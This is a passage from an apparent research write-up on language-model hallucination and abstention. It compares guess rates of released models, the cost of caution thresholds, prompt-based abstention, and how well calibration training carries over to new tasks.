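It is also unclear why the cap helps as much as it does. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO's push on the margin is 0.05 at the start and about 0.002 when βΔ reaches 3.8. The cap therefore removes only pushes that have already shrunk to about 4% of their initial size or less. Those small pushes may add up over many passes, or the cap may work mainly by limiting how far the model memorises its 3,000 training pairs. The steady accuracy in the last column fits either explanation.

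The cap had almost no effect on Qwen3 8B, where ordinary DPO hadn't widened the gap between the top two tokens. The theory predicts this, but the result also means the remedy may help only some models.

### Evidence from released models

Abstention changes much more between released models than in these experiments, but there is much less information about the cause. In a blog post about their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA. The guess rates are calculated from their figures.

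| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong (error rate) | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 33% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors but also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so greater knowledge can't explain the improvement. Its behaviour changed on questions it couldn't answer, which makes post-training a plausible cause.

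But this is still an inference, because the post doesn't say what OpenAI changed in training and the sizes of the two models are not public. The post cites the company's Model Spec, a public guide to how its models should behave, which says that admitting uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. But a written policy doesn't show which training step put it into effect. The full GPT-5 had a guess rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience two months later, which suggests that the change didn't reach every model in the generation to the same degree. That was a different test and a larger model, however, so the two results can't be compared directly.

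The guess rate fell even further for Google's models, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts Argon 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on its Intelligence Index and attributes the gain to fewer hallucinations and stronger agentic skills. Outside measurements can't show what changed in training, and more than seven months separated the two models, long enough for Google to change the base model as well as the post-training. The cause of OpenAI's drop with GPT-6 Astra is just as hard to determine, but both falls show that a more capable model doesn't have to guess more.

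### What caution costs

Even a perfectly calibrated model has to withhold some right answers to avoid wrong ones. Suppose it is asked 100 questions and is 90% confident in 40 of its answers, 60% confident in another 30, and 20% confident in the remaining 30.

| Rule | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Answer if confidence is at least 50% | 54 | 16 | 6 |
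| Answer if confidence is at least 80% | 36 | 4 | 24 |

The 50% rule avoids 24 wrong answers and loses six right ones. Raising the threshold to 80% avoids 12 more wrong answers but loses another 18 right ones. That tradeoff makes sense for questions about medical doses but probably not for pub quizzes. If the model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, every rule withholds the same fraction of right answers as of wrong ones.

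Asking an existing assistant to be careful can do more harm than good. A cautious prompt that Huang and colleagues tried on Llama 3 8B kept only 65.2% of the correct answers and removed few high-probability errors. Asking the model to review its answer in a second turn kept 81.4% and removed 4.9% of those errors, but on Llama 3.1 8B the same review kept only 1.9% of the correct answers. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers was safer, keeping 97.4% and removing 6.8% of the errors.

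These figures may somewhat understate the benefit of the cautious prompt because they count only errors with a probability of at least 0.95. The prompt may also have prevented many wrong answers below that level, and those abstentions would have helped users too.

The comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that training can achieve a much better trade-off, since the newer model's error rate was 49 percentage points lower and its accuracy only two points lower. The newer model may have been able to answer more questions correctly than the older one, in which case it withheld more right answers than the small drop in accuracy implies. It also answered only 48% of the questions, and users may switch from a product that declines half their questions to one that guesses.

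### Does calibration carry over to new tasks?

RLCR's improvement in calibration carried over in part to kinds of question not used in training. After training on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error was 0.21 on the six other datasets. This was less than half of RLVR's 0.46, but seven times RLCR's 0.03 on HotpotQA itself. The six datasets included trivia answered from memory, school mathematics and graduate-level science, so the model had learned something more general than how to notice a missing paragraph.

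Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence in different answers to the same question was consistent. If only one answer can be right, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was still confident in contradictory answers, though less so than after RLVR.

Better calibration on other subjects sometimes came with lower accuracy. Before applying RLCR to one mathematics model, the researchers warmed it up with SFT on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek R1. This model had the lowest calibration error on other subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy on them was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. They suspect that the warm-up caused the model to lose some of what it had learned.

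The evidence that the other remedies work on new tasks is weaker. *Know When You're Wrong* trained and tested its model on the same seven tasks, so its calibration error of 0.034 should be compared with RLCR's result on HotpotQA, not with RLCR's results on new datasets. Leng and colleagues trained on about 20,000 prompts from a general collection and tested on six separate benchmarks, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. But their models mainly learned to state lower confidence, which carries over easily to new tasks and can make a model underconfident on those where it is usually right.

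Long tasks add another difficulty because a model may have to judge its chances of success many steps before the outcome is known. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on simulated household tasks to state at every step how confident it was that the attempt would succeed. Training cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate, but AUROC over the first three steps improved by only 0.05 to 0.10. The agent learned to recognise from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish failing from successful attempts at the same task.
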